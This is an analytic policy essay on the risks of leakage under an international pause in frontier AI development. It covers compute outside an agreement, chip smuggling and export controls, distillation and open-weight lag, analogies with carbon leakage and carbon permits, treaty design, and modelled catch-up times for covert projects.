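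CSIS expects this strategy to fail in the long run, because by 2030 a single frontier model might need millions of chips. That argument assumes that frontier models will keep needing more compute. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site will exceed all of China's present compute in little more than a year. But if the United States pauses, the compute China needs to match the frontier stops growing, and a cluster that would otherwise have been far too small in 2030 may be large enough.

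For the same reason, the share of compute outside an agreement is a poor measure of danger. One project with 1 million H100e has only 2.5% of 40 million, but it could be more dangerous than 7 million H100e spread over fifty countries. An estimate of a pause's value therefore needs the size of the largest outside project as well as the outside total. Gan's model comes close to this because it treats the follower's whole frontier programme as one project.

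### How fast the outside stock could grow

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) contrasts this with a surge in 2023, when Epoch AI puts growth at roughly sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

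The total stock of compute, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold, because newer chips are better suited to that work. If agents do much of the research during a pause, H100e will understate how quickly the capacity for that research is growing.

Compute that grows 2.6-fold a year doubles in just under nine months, whereas Gan assumes six. Slower growth would make the response window shrink more slowly, so an agreement could last longer than in Gan's baseline. But Gan's figure describes frontier developers, whose compute may grow faster than the world's, and the seven-month doubling time for the largest sites is much closer to six.

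Compounding also changes the meaning of the outside share. Suppose the United States pauses alone and stops adding chips, while everyone else's stock continues to grow 2.6-fold a year. The outside 28% would match the frozen American stock after one year, and China's 10% would match it by itself after just over two. (A pause in training doesn't have to include a freeze on buying chips.)

Outsiders can grow this quickly only if somebody sells them chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, as 何 reports, and China's domestic alternative is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory chips in 2028 would bring Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

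Taiwan's membership could therefore matter more than one would expect from the number of chips in its data centres. An agreement that included the countries along the chip supply chain would leave China with its present stock of chips, Huawei's output and whatever it could smuggle. If those countries stayed out, China could move towards parity by buying chips from them.

The American government could also give up this advantage without any cheating, by allowing chip exports. CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these exports would provide more than four times as much compute as the median smuggling estimate. So far, Beijing has been more reluctant than Washington to allow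 the sales. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Letting those chips in would give China nearly as much compute as smugglers are thought to have brought in over two years.

### Distillation and the open-weight lag

Compute outside an agreement can be measured as a share of total compute, but know-how is better measured as a delay, because a country that learns something three months late still learns all of it.

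Developers can learn from a leader through distillation, or training on the outputs of its models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

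Moonshot, one of the accused companies, had already denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model, saying the performance came from original changes to the model's architecture. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that Moonshot produced a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is weak evidence against the American view, because Moonshot could have collected the outputs earlier, or the defences might not work very well.

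Moonshot also publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run its models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such *open-weight* models trail the best publicly available closed ones. For each open model, Raschka finds the first closed model to reach the same score on a combined index of tests and counts the days since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because 29 more days had passed.

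Other measures show longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with private questions.

| What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Combined index, best open model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Combined index, best American open model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
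| Epoch AI's own combined index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that open developers do better on tests they can prepare for. If so, a lag based on public tests is too short. The choice of index also matters. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1, but Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found it ahead of Fable 5.1 and three points behind the leader on a different index.

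### What the lag can't show about a pause

A lag of three to ten months is consistent with the American lead over China of four to eight months that Lifland and colleagues give. But the lag doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from diffusion, which determines how long China would take to catch up if the United States stopped. A country that copied everything four months late and a country that started four months late but copied nothing would both have a lag of four months. If the leader halted, the country that copied nothing would catch up in about four months, while the one that copied everything would slow down as it ran out of things to copy. Lag data therefore can't confirm Gan's estimate that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

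To separate the effects of diffusion and the follower's own research, researchers would need to see diffusion change while that research stayed the same. The defences against distillation came close to such a test. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release and K3.1 Pro 64 days behind, so the lag didn't grow after the defences went up. But two releases from one company aren't enough to draw a conclusion, and distillation is only one channel. Knowledge would still spread through published research, staff who change jobs and stolen secrets.

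Raschka also points out that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If they hold a model back for three months (an invented figure), K3.1 Pro's lag at release was about five months, not 64 days. During a pause, the secrets that matter are those of the unreleased model, which outsiders can't distil because they can't use it.

Models already in use would stay available during a pause, so outsiders could keep distilling them. As in Gan's model, this would help them approach the frozen frontier but not pass it. Any further progress would depend on an outsider's own research and chips.

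Open weights also weaken any agreement, however many countries join. If the US and China both join, Moonshot can stop releasing new models, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. A covert project in any country can start from a model a few months behind the public frontier instead of training its own. Running a model doesn't always take a large cluster, either. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within about a year.

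### How a treaty would differ from export controls

A chip-smuggling operation of the same size should be harder to run under a treaty than under American export controls. China never agreed to the controls, and selling restricted chips is legal there, so smugglers risk enforcement only until the chips arrive. American inspectors also can't visit Chinese data centres to count the chips. A treaty would oblige China's police to help and allow inspectors to visit.

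Companies on both sides of the chip trade also want it to continue. Buyers in China have paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips, and sellers lose revenue when the US restricts exports. The US has also reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip, restricting exports in April 2025 and lifting the restriction in July, after which China limited imports of the chip. A treaty that allowed existing AI services to continue would leave much of this demand in place, though it might reduce the reward for building the largest clusters.

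Enforcement has become stricter, but Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that chips are still being smuggled and that American policymakers are considering ways to verify their location. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, had already called for stronger measures. Better tracking of new chips would also help a treaty, but it can't locate chips that are already missing.

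In other respects a treaty is harder to enforce. Smugglers are mostly private traders, who give up when the profit no longer covers the risk, whereas a government that thinks control of the future is at stake may accept almost any risk or expense. It also doesn't need to smuggle in chips if the country already has enough. And a treaty has to control what people do with chips, which is harder to observe than a shipment.

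The smuggled chips would be an early test of any agreement with China, because their owners would have to declare hardware that had reached them in breach of American law. They might hide the chips if they expected sanctions for declaring them. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would remove that reason for hiding them, but it would also reward buyers who had ignored the export controls, which an American government might find hard to accept.

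## Carbon leakage and how far the comparison holds

Most of the compute outside an agreement would be there even without a pause. There is no direct evidence of how much a pause would add to it, because no government has tried one. Climate economists have studied the equivalent question for greenhouse gases.

*Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law* (Pirlot, 2024) describes two main channels through which one country's climate measures can raise emissions abroad. In the *competitiveness channel*, a carbon price makes steel or cement more expensive to produce at home, so factories move abroad or foreign factories sell more. In the *fuel-price channel*, a country that burns less coal and oil lowers their world price, so other countries burn more. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) also describes a *technology channel*, which usually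 lowers emissions abroad. Companies that have to pay for carbon develop cleaner methods, and foreign companies adopt them. If this effect outweighs the others, leakage is negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country cuts its emissions by 100 tons. Abroad, steel production that moves there adds 12 tons, cheaper fuel adds 8, and the spread of cleaner technology removes 5. Emissions abroad rise by 15 tons, so the leakage rate is 15% and global emissions fall by 85 tons. To cut global emissions by 100 tons at the same leakage rate, the country would have to cut about 118 tons at home.

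### Modelled and measured rates

Chen and colleagues reviewed studies of emissions trading systems, in which companies need a permit for every ton they emit. The 25 modelling studies with comparable results estimated leakage rates from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Models that simulate a whole economy give rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models, which explains some of the spread.

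The modelled leakage rate also depends on membership, falling by about 4.7 points for every additional 10 percentage points of global emissions that a scheme covers. Some members can lower it much more. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage from European policy through the competitiveness channel falls from 28% to 3% if China joins. The level of the carbon price makes almost no difference.

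Researchers who look at what happened after a scheme began have found less leakage, except in investment.

| What the studies measured | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| International trade | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between American states | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Shifts to a company's own unregulated sites | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment outside the scheme | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

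These are effect sizes, not leakage rates, so they are not directly comparable with the 27%. Other researchers have estimated leakage rates from historical data. *Addressing Carbon Leakage*, a guide from the environmental think tank IISD, reports an average of 25% from the International Monetary Fund. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and finds an average of 14% but a median of about 3%. A minority of cases, chiefly small open economies and industries such as basic metals, raise the average.

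Models and measurements differ partly because they cover different things. A model can include every channel and hold everything else constant, but its answer depends on its assumptions. Measurements usually cover one channel at a time, and a recession or a change in fuel prices can hide the effect. Chen and colleagues add that most of the trade studies cover the early years of the European scheme, when vulnerable industries received free permits and had little reason to leave. But many models assume that capital can't move between countries, so they miss the investment leakage that the measurements find.

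Chinese pilot schemes drove investment elsewhere at an average carbon price of $5 a ton, while the European scheme, with higher prices, has had little measurable effect on trade. This may be because leakage depends more on how easily an activity can move than on how high the carbon price is. Moving to the next province is easier than moving to another continent. Electricity crosses American state lines on existing wires, and in models of California's scheme and similar ones, leakage exceeds 40%.

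### Charging for carbon at the border

The usual remedy is a *border adjustment*, which makes importers pay the carbon price that domestic producers pay. In the models Chen and colleagues reviewed, it lowers the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points. *Climate Protection Scenarios until 2050 Considering CO2 Price Differences and Carbon Leakage* (2025), which runs two very different models of European policy, also finds that an effective adjustment can do a lot to counter leakage.

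A charge on imports has gaps, however. IISD explains that it does nothing for domestic companies that compete in foreign markets. Foreign producers can also send their cleanest goods to the country with the charge and sell the dirtier ones elsewhere, without changing how they make either. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) points out that two identical products from the same country can have very different carbon footprints, so the right charge is hard to calculate. Even a perfect charge would leave the problem of *free riding*, in which countries benefit from others' cuts without making any themselves.

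Members of a pause could adopt their own version of a carbon border tax by barring companies from selling them services based on models trained outside the rules. A company that moved abroad to escape the pause would then lose some of its best customers. But it could sell members an older, permitted model and use the stronger one elsewhere, much as a foreign steelmaker can sell its cleaner steel to countries with a border tax and the rest to other countries. The ban would also put little pressure on a government that wants AI for its army, because that government doesn't need to sell anything.

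### Would AI companies leave?

The best-known worry about leakage is that a pause would push AI development into laxer jurisdictions. A contributor to an online debate in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model, predicted that if only Western countries paused, illegal laboratories would train models remotely on foreign hardware, and the least cautious researchers would join foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. The contributor also expected governments outside the pause to pour money into AI to get ahead while they could.

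Despite this list, the contributor expected progress outside the pause to continue at a somewhat reduced pace. If that means slower than without the pause, net leakage would be negative. A frontier training run also now takes about seventy times as much compute as it did in 2023, if the long-run trend has continued, so a remote laboratory would need a much bigger host.

In another forum thread, a critic asked which jurisdictions were laxer, since Silicon Valley was already close to the laxest place for technology. The reply was that if the West paused, every country that didn't would be laxer. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that those countries have the chips, power or money a frontier company would need to operate there.

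AI companies have used the leakage argument. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with minimal oversight. The article disputes the premise that safety rules slow companies down prohibitively, and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. This answer is reasonable for ordinary safety rules but less useful for defending a pause, which slows companies down on purpose.

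Evidence from other kinds of computing is mixed. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) finds that some bans increased the world's emissions, which means a leakage rate above 100%. Bitcoin miners can relocate more easily than AI companies, though, because they need little besides machines and electricity. In *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) assessed whether carbon prices on electricity would drive AI data centres abroad. INFRAS, one of the institutes involved, reports in its summary, *Artificial intelligence and climate change*, that they concluded the risk is probably limited for now, because computing capacity is so scarce that companies are unlikely to relocate it strategically. But a pause would give companies a much stronger reason to relocate than a carbon price does, because it would forbid some computing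 rather than just make it more expensive.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, is the most detailed reply to the relocation argument. It argues that the president could block a company's departure without asking Congress. AI chips fall under American export rules, and shipping them abroad counts as an export even if the company still owns them. Emergency powers would let the president freeze funds and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and could cover model weights.

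Redwood Research considers it close to impossible for a frontier company to leave the United States secretly. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. If it abandoned its American chips and started again abroad, it would struggle to replace them, because the US government could threaten any manufacturer that supplied it. It would also lose access to American investors and to every bank that wants to do business in the United States.

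This is a strong argument that whole companies would stay, particularly since a government that had just imposed a pause would be keen to enforce it. It is weaker on individuals. Redwood Research accepts that they could probably leave with their own money, but thinks their knowledge wouldn't be enough to compete with the American companies they had left. During a pause, however, those companies would not be advancing, so a group of defectors would only need to catch up and go a little further. A foreign company that already had chips might also pay very well for their help.

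The other is rented computing power, which crosses borders by cable much as electricity does. A developer can stay where it is and train on rented chips in a country outside the agreement. American law could forbid American companies from doing this and restrict American-owned data centres abroad, but it has less power over foreign developers and foreign data centre owners. Redwood Research's argument also does not cover a rival that was already abroad and decides to spend more.

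### Cheaper chips and scarcer know-how

Chip prices could cause leakage under a pause, much as coal and oil prices do in the fuel-price channel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members buy 80 of every 100 new AI chips and outsiders buy 20. A pause leads members to buy 40 fewer, the price drops, and outsiders buy 10 more. The leakage rate is 10 divided by 40, or 25%, which is close to the average for carbon. But outsiders' purchases have risen by half. When members buy most of the chips, even a modest leakage rate can greatly increase a small rival's purchases.

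The effect could be small if members kept buying chips to serve customers, because the price would then hardly fall. Chip-making countries could also refuse to sell to outsiders, which oil exporters rarely have a reason to do. Pirlot notes that the fuel-price channel also limits itself, because extra demand abroad pushes the price back up. The same should hold for chips.

The comparison is weaker for the technology channel. A carbon price encourages companies to emit less for each ton of steel, which is the policy's goal, but a limit on compute encourages AI companies to get more capability out of each chip, which a pause is meant to prevent. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American export controls gave Chinese developers this incentive, and they credit it with DeepSeek's efficient methods. They welcome the result because they want AI to use less energy. Under a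 pause, the same methods would help anyone with a small or hidden stock of chips.

Negative leakage in AI therefore has to come from know-how that the leader stops producing. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, a follower that depends mostly on diffusion takes 12 months to close a gap of 100 units. A leader that pauses for those 12 months, and would otherwise have advanced 16.7 units a month, gives up 200 units of progress. The follower would also have gained 200 units without the pause but gains only 100. Progress falls by 200 units inside the pause and by 100 outside it, so the leakage rate is −50%.

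A leakage rate of −50% would be a very good result for a climate agreement, but here the leader has still lost its whole lead. The figure also leaves out any extra spending by the follower in response to the pause, which is the kind of leakage most people worry about.

### Adding up tons or crossing a threshold

No published estimate of a pause's value appears to use a carbon-style leakage rate. The closest is a remark in the thread about laxer jurisdictions, by the contributor who defended that phrase. The contributor thought an American pause would slow AI development materially but that the world would later regain some of the lost ground, and left open whether that would be 10%, 50% or 90%. These figures aren't quite leakage rates, because they cover faster growth after the pause as well as movement abroad.

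Borrowing the 27% from climate research wouldn't fill the gap, because carbon and AI cause harm differently. As Pirlot says, emissions have the same effect on the climate wherever they occur. A country that cuts 100 tons with 10% leakage therefore loses a tenth of the benefit, whereas a single AI project that goes too far may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

In an invented example, the members of a pause give up 100 units of progress. Without leakage, a single outside project would complete 20 units during the pause, and AI becomes dangerous at 25. With 4% leakage, all of it going to that project, the project reaches 24 units and the pause loses none of its benefit. With 6%, it reaches 26 and the pause may lose nearly all of its benefit. If the same 6 units were spread across six projects that had barely started, they would do no harm. If the outside project would have reached 26 units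 anyway, the pause could fail even with no leakage.

Nobody knows where the threshold is, which makes the contrast with carbon less sharp. The risk added by leakage is the probability that the threshold lies in the extra distance that leakage lets the outside project cover. If an analyst thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, moving the project from 20 to 26 adds six percentage points of risk. Risk then grows in proportion to leakage, much as harm does with carbon. If the range is instead 20 to 30, the same leakage adds 60 points. If the analyst is sure the threshold is above 50, it adds none. A leakage rate can therefore be useful, but only together with the position of the leading outsider and a view about where the danger starts.

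Climate change also has thresholds. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) models tipping points and finds that the threat of one makes countries more inclined to free-ride and shrinks the group that cooperates. But a climate tipping point depends on total warming, to which every ton of emissions contributes, while the threshold for AI more plausibly applies to the most advanced single project.

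The research project AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's classification of global public goods to AI. In this classification, cutting emissions depends on the total effort of all countries, while nuclear non-proliferation depends on countries showing restraint. AI Impacts puts restraint among governments building superintelligence in the second group. Barrett has another category for goods that depend on the weakest effort, such as eradicating a disease. A pause also partly fits this category if a single reckless project is enough to cause a catastrophe.

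A ton of carbon dioxide also does the same harm whoever emits it, but a unit of AI progress may be more dangerous when the developer takes fewer precautions. The people who move abroad to avoid a pause may well be the less careful ones, in which case a low leakage rate would understate the harm.

### Permits for compute

Some writers want to borrow carbon markets as well as the concept of leakage. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would cap the total compute for such runs, and developers would need permits for what they use. Christoph argues that compute is easy to regulate because cloud providers already meter and bill it.

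The permits would be *risk-weighted*. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with better ones would need fewer permits for the same run. If the multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 (invented figures), the safest developer would need 500 permits for a run of 1,000 units, and the most careless would need 1,500. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme, and auction revenue would help poorer countries build their own capacity to audit and evaluate AI.

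Christoph warns against pushing the comparison with carbon too far. "Compute is not harm", he writes, and permits would be one layer among several. He expects it to be hard to define high-stakes runs, to stop developers from splitting their work to stay under the threshold, and to keep the monitoring from turning into government surveillance. Carbon markets also took years to work properly. The European market issued too many permits at first, although the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%.

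If permits for AI compute can be traded, one company could buy them up and carry out a single enormous run, so the scheme would need to limit each run as well as the total. Carbon trading doesn't need a similar limit because it doesn't matter which factory emits a ton. The risk weights also loosen the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, 1,000 permits would cover 2,000 units of compute. That may be acceptable when the aim is safer development, but it doesn't suit a pause.

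The carbon market's defence against leakage would also suit a pause badly. Bornstein and Bedi explain that the leading schemes hand out many permits for free to discourage companies from leaving, most often in proportion to what each company produces, so a steelmaker that makes more steel gets more permits. A scheme that gave AI companies more permits for building more frontier models would keep them from leaving, but it would also reward them for doing what the pause is meant to stop.

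### Treaties that enforce themselves

Barrett treats leakage as part of a larger problem of treaty design. A climate treaty has to persuade countries to join, make members comply, and still require enough of them to matter. Fixing one of these often weakens another. When the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Canada and Japan were worried about leakage and demanded more generous accounting as a condition of staying. These concessions gained the treaty members but removed much of its effect.

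Kyoto's penalty for cheating was equally weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tons was supposed to cut an extra 130 in the next period, but it could first insist on a higher limit for that period, or fail to comply again. Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute in 2003, when the United States dropped illegal tariffs on steel because the European Union was about to retaliate with tariffs.

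Barrett's model of success is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It bans trade in these chemicals between members and non-members, and rich members pay the compliance costs of developing ones. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India had planned to expand its production but signed in 1992, after its potential market shrank and it was promised payments for joining. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the trade ban. Countries believed the threat because members would have benefited from the reduction in leakage if they had carried it out.

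A treaty of this kind is *self-enforcing*, meaning that countries join and comply because it is in their own interest. Without extra incentives, few treaties would attract many members. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews the theory, in which an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Early models by Barrett and others found that typically only two or three countries join, because the rest do better by free riding. This is a bad result for the climate, but it would be less bad for AI if the two members were the United States and China, which together have about 82% of the compute.

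Gan's agreement game applies the same test to an AI pause, but it lacks a good punishment because resuming the race raises the risk for everyone, including the punishing country. Barrett's steel tariffs worked because they would have hurt mainly the offender.

Cutting off the supply of chips comes closer to that model. It would hurt a country that stayed out or cheated, and the threat is believable because members would benefit from carrying it out. It could be very effective against countries without their own chip industry. The United States has already used much of this threat against China, and its remaining leverage is the offer to lift the export controls. Lifting them would put more chips in the country that an American government would most want to restrain, unless the chips went into data centres that inspectors could visit, as in Plan A. A cut-off would also be slow to stop a covert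 project, which would already have its chips.

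## How far the claimed risk reduction moves when the assumptions change

The published cases mostly describe different agreements, so some of the disagreement about what a pause would achieve comes from differences in who takes part and what happens if the pause fails.

| Case | Whom the rule binds | How compliance enters | Compute outside or hidden | How know-how spreads | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
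| Bostrom's timing models | Everyone, in effect | Full compliance; cheating appears only in a list of possible harms | None | Outside the model | Outside the model |
| Gan's risk ceilings | One company | Full compliance | None; a 12-month deadline stands in for a rival | Outside the model | Outside the model |
| Gan's pause by the leader alone | The leading country | The leader complies; the follower never joins | The follower's own research matches what 1.7% of the leader's compute could do | Closes 10.6% of the gap each month | The follower may overtake |
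| Gan's mutual pause | Two countries | Each complies if cheating doesn't pay | Same follower | Same rate, but only if the follower cheats | A race if inspectors are in time, a breakout if not |
| American pacing (Lifland and colleagues) | American companies | Auditors inside the companies | China's whole programme | Distillation and theft | The United States speeds up again |
| Plan A | The United States and China, ideally all major powers | 50% risk of breakdown and 20% risk from covert projects over ten years | Median of 0.5% of world compute | Covert projects can use 38% of progress | A race with far more chips, unless their owners destroy them |
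| MIRI's draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | A coalition led by the United States and China | Registration and inspections, with no probability of cheating | Clusters of up to 16 H100e go unregistered | A ban on dangerous research slows it | Leaders tolerate the risk or race |
| American chip export controls (Epoch AI) | Sellers of American chips; China never agreed | Estimates of actual smuggling | 660,000 smuggled H100e, a third of China's compute | Outside the estimate | Smuggling continues |

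Only Plan A gives a probability that the agreement fails. It calls for a deal between "all major world powers", Axios reports, but its estimates of cheating are mainly about China.

Failure also does less harm in some cases than in others. If China doesn't follow an American slowdown and is about to take the lead, Lifland and colleagues expect the United States to speed up again. They think such a slowdown could gain a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. But they point out that an international agreement leaves more unused chips for a race if it collapses. They want governments to act now to limit "dark compute", chips that nobody in the agreement monitors.

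### How long a small project needs to catch up

Gan's appendix has a formula for a follower that copies nothing and depends entirely on its own research. If the leader stops and the follower is L months behind, the follower draws level after

T = (1/γ)·ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL))/κ]

Here κ is the follower's research speed as a fraction of the leader's, and γ is the rate at which research speeds up as compute grows. Gan assumes that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so κ is the square root of the ratio of the follower's compute to the leader's. If compute doubles every six months, research speed doubles every twelve months, and γ is (ln 2)/12 per month.

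The formula is easier to follow in terms of work. If L is six months, the follower has to repeat what the leader did in its last six months. The leader had fewer chips then, so with its present chips it could do the same work in (1 − e^(−γL))/γ, or 5.07, months. A follower at a tenth of the leader's speed therefore needs 50.7 months if its compute stays fixed:

T = (1 − e^(−γL))/(γκ)

If its compute keeps growing, it speeds up, and the time falls to 24 months. Better AI models also speed up research, but they help both countries equally at any given level of capability, so they don't affect the comparison.

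| Project's share of the leader's compute | Research speed relative to the leader | Catch-up time if its compute doubles every 6 months | Catch-up time if its compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 28 months | 72 months |
| 1% | 10% | 24 | 51 |
| 10% | 32% | 11 | 16 |
| 25% | 50% | 8 | 10 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.4 | 5 |

Only the 4.4 months is Gan's own result. The other times are arithmetic from the two formulas.

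The column with growing compute suits a country outside the agreement that can still buy chips. To catch up in 28 months, a covert 0.5% project would have to hide a 26-fold increase in compute from inspectors who track new chips. The column with frozen compute is therefore the better guide to covert projects, though it ignores chips that wear out.

These are shares of the leader's compute, while Plan A's 0.5% is a share of the world's compute. If the United States holds 72% of the world's compute, Plan A's median project has about 0.7% of the American total, and with frozen compute it catches up in 61 months instead of 72. China as a whole, with about a seventh of the American total, would need about 10 months to catch up if it kept adding chips and 14 if it didn't.

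We can also start from the length of the pause and calculate how much compute a project would need to catch up before it ends. For a one-year pause, a project would need at least 18% of the leader's compute, if that compute is frozen. The threshold falls to 4.5% for a two-year pause and 0.18% for a ten-year pause. Plan A's 80% interval for China's hidden compute runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world total, so most projects in that range would reach the frozen frontier before a ten-year pause ended.

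The most dangerous AI may be well beyond the frontier, so reaching the frontier isn't a catastrophe in itself. If its compute stayed fixed, the 0.5% project would take 37 years to complete Gan's entire takeoff. If its compute doubled every six months, it would take less than five years but end with about 700 times as many chips as it started with.

A larger lead can make up for a rival's larger stock of chips. In Gan's agreement game, for cooperation with a rival that copies nothing to be supportable at the outset, the leader must be at least 11.6 months ahead if the rival has as much compute, 7.3 months if it has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. Deterring a rival that has equal compute and is six months behind takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring Gan's usual follower.

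### The square root, and what a project can copy

The square root matters more than any plausible error in the 0.5%. Gan chose it as an assumption about diminishing returns. Some assumption of this kind makes intuitive sense because researchers often need the result of one experiment before designing the next, even if extra chips let them run more experiments at once. Nobody knows how strong this effect will be when AI does most of the research.

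Changing the rule changes both κ and γ, because the rule affects how much a small stock of chips can do and how much growth in that stock helps. The table shows the 0.5% project under three rules, again calculated from Gan's formula.

| How research speed depends on compute | Speed of the 0.5% project relative to the leader | Catch-up time, growing compute | Catch-up time, frozen compute |
|---|---|---|---|
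| Fourth root | 27% | 16 months | 21 months |
| Square root (Gan's assumption) | 7% | 28 months | 72 months |
| One for one | 0.5% | 40 months | 866 months (72 years) |

A covert project with 0.5% of compute is of little concern if research scales one for one with compute and inspectors stop the project from growing, but it catches up in under two years if research scales with the fourth root of compute. Doubling the project's share has a smaller effect. Under Gan's rule, going from 0.5% to 1% shortens the catch-up time from 72 months to 51.

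The growing-compute column varies much less. Under the one-for-one rule, the project starts much more slowly but then gains more from each new chip. An analyst who changed κ but forgot to change γ would get 71 months instead of 40.

All these catch-up times leave out diffusion, which helps small projects most. If the 0.5% project closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month by copying, as Gan's follower does, then Gan's equation for the follower, with the square-root rule, gives a catch-up time of about 15 months instead of 28 with growing compute, and about 20 months instead of 72 with frozen compute. Diffusion helps Gan's usual follower less, cutting its catch-up time from about 20 months to 12.

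The 10.6% comes from a calibration for a national programme that is six months behind. A covert project might learn faster if former employees of the leading companies run it, or more slowly if it is cut off from the outside world. Copying also stops helping once the project reaches the frontier frozen by the pause. Even so, inspectors who freeze a covert project's compute may have much less time than the project's small share of chips suggests.

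### Plan A with a chance of failure

The accounting formula can combine Plan A's 95% chance of a "great future" if the deal holds, the 20% chance with no slowdown and the 50% chance of breakdown. The signs are reversed because the first two are chances of a good outcome:

Gain = q·95% + (1 − q)·GF − 20%

GF is the chance of a great future if the deal fails. If a failed deal simply returns the world to 20%, then

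Gain = 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20 − 20 = 37.5 percentage points

This is half of the original 75 points. The co-author who gave the 95% and 20% figures did not publish this combination, and the 50% figure comes from a colleague.

His 20% risk from covert projects could lower q further, depending on how often the two failures coincide. If covert projects succeed only where the deal breaks down anyway, q stays at 50%. If the two never coincide, q is 30% and the gain falls to 22.5 points. (This counts projects that were only on track to overtake the deal as failures too.)

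| Chance of a great future after a failure | Gain at q = 100% | at q = 50% | at q = 30% | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, the figure for a crude slowdown that lasts | 75 points | 52.5 points | 43.5 points | none |
| 20%, the same as no slowdown | 75 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 75 | 32.5 | 15.5 | 12% |
| 0% | 75 | 27.5 | 8.5 | 21% |

Even if a failed deal would reduce the chance of a great future to zero, Plan A is worth trying on these numbers if it has better than about a one-in-five chance of holding. The threshold is this low largely because the co-author gives the alternative only a 20% chance of a great future, so a failed deal can't lower that chance by more than 20 points.

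Someone more optimistic about a world without a slowdown has more to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a great future is 80% with no slowdown, 95% if the deal holds and 60% if it fails. Failure again lowers the chance by 20 points, but success now raises it by only 15, so the deal needs a 57% chance of holding to break even. At the estimated 50% chance of breakdown, it would fall short.

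The choice between Plan A and a crude slowdown also depends on what happens if Plan A fails. At q = 50%, Plan A gives a 57.5% chance of a great future if failure returns the world to the baseline, but 47.5% if failure leaves no chance of one. A crude slowdown that was certain to hold would give a 50% chance, so it would be worse than Plan A in the first case and better in the second.

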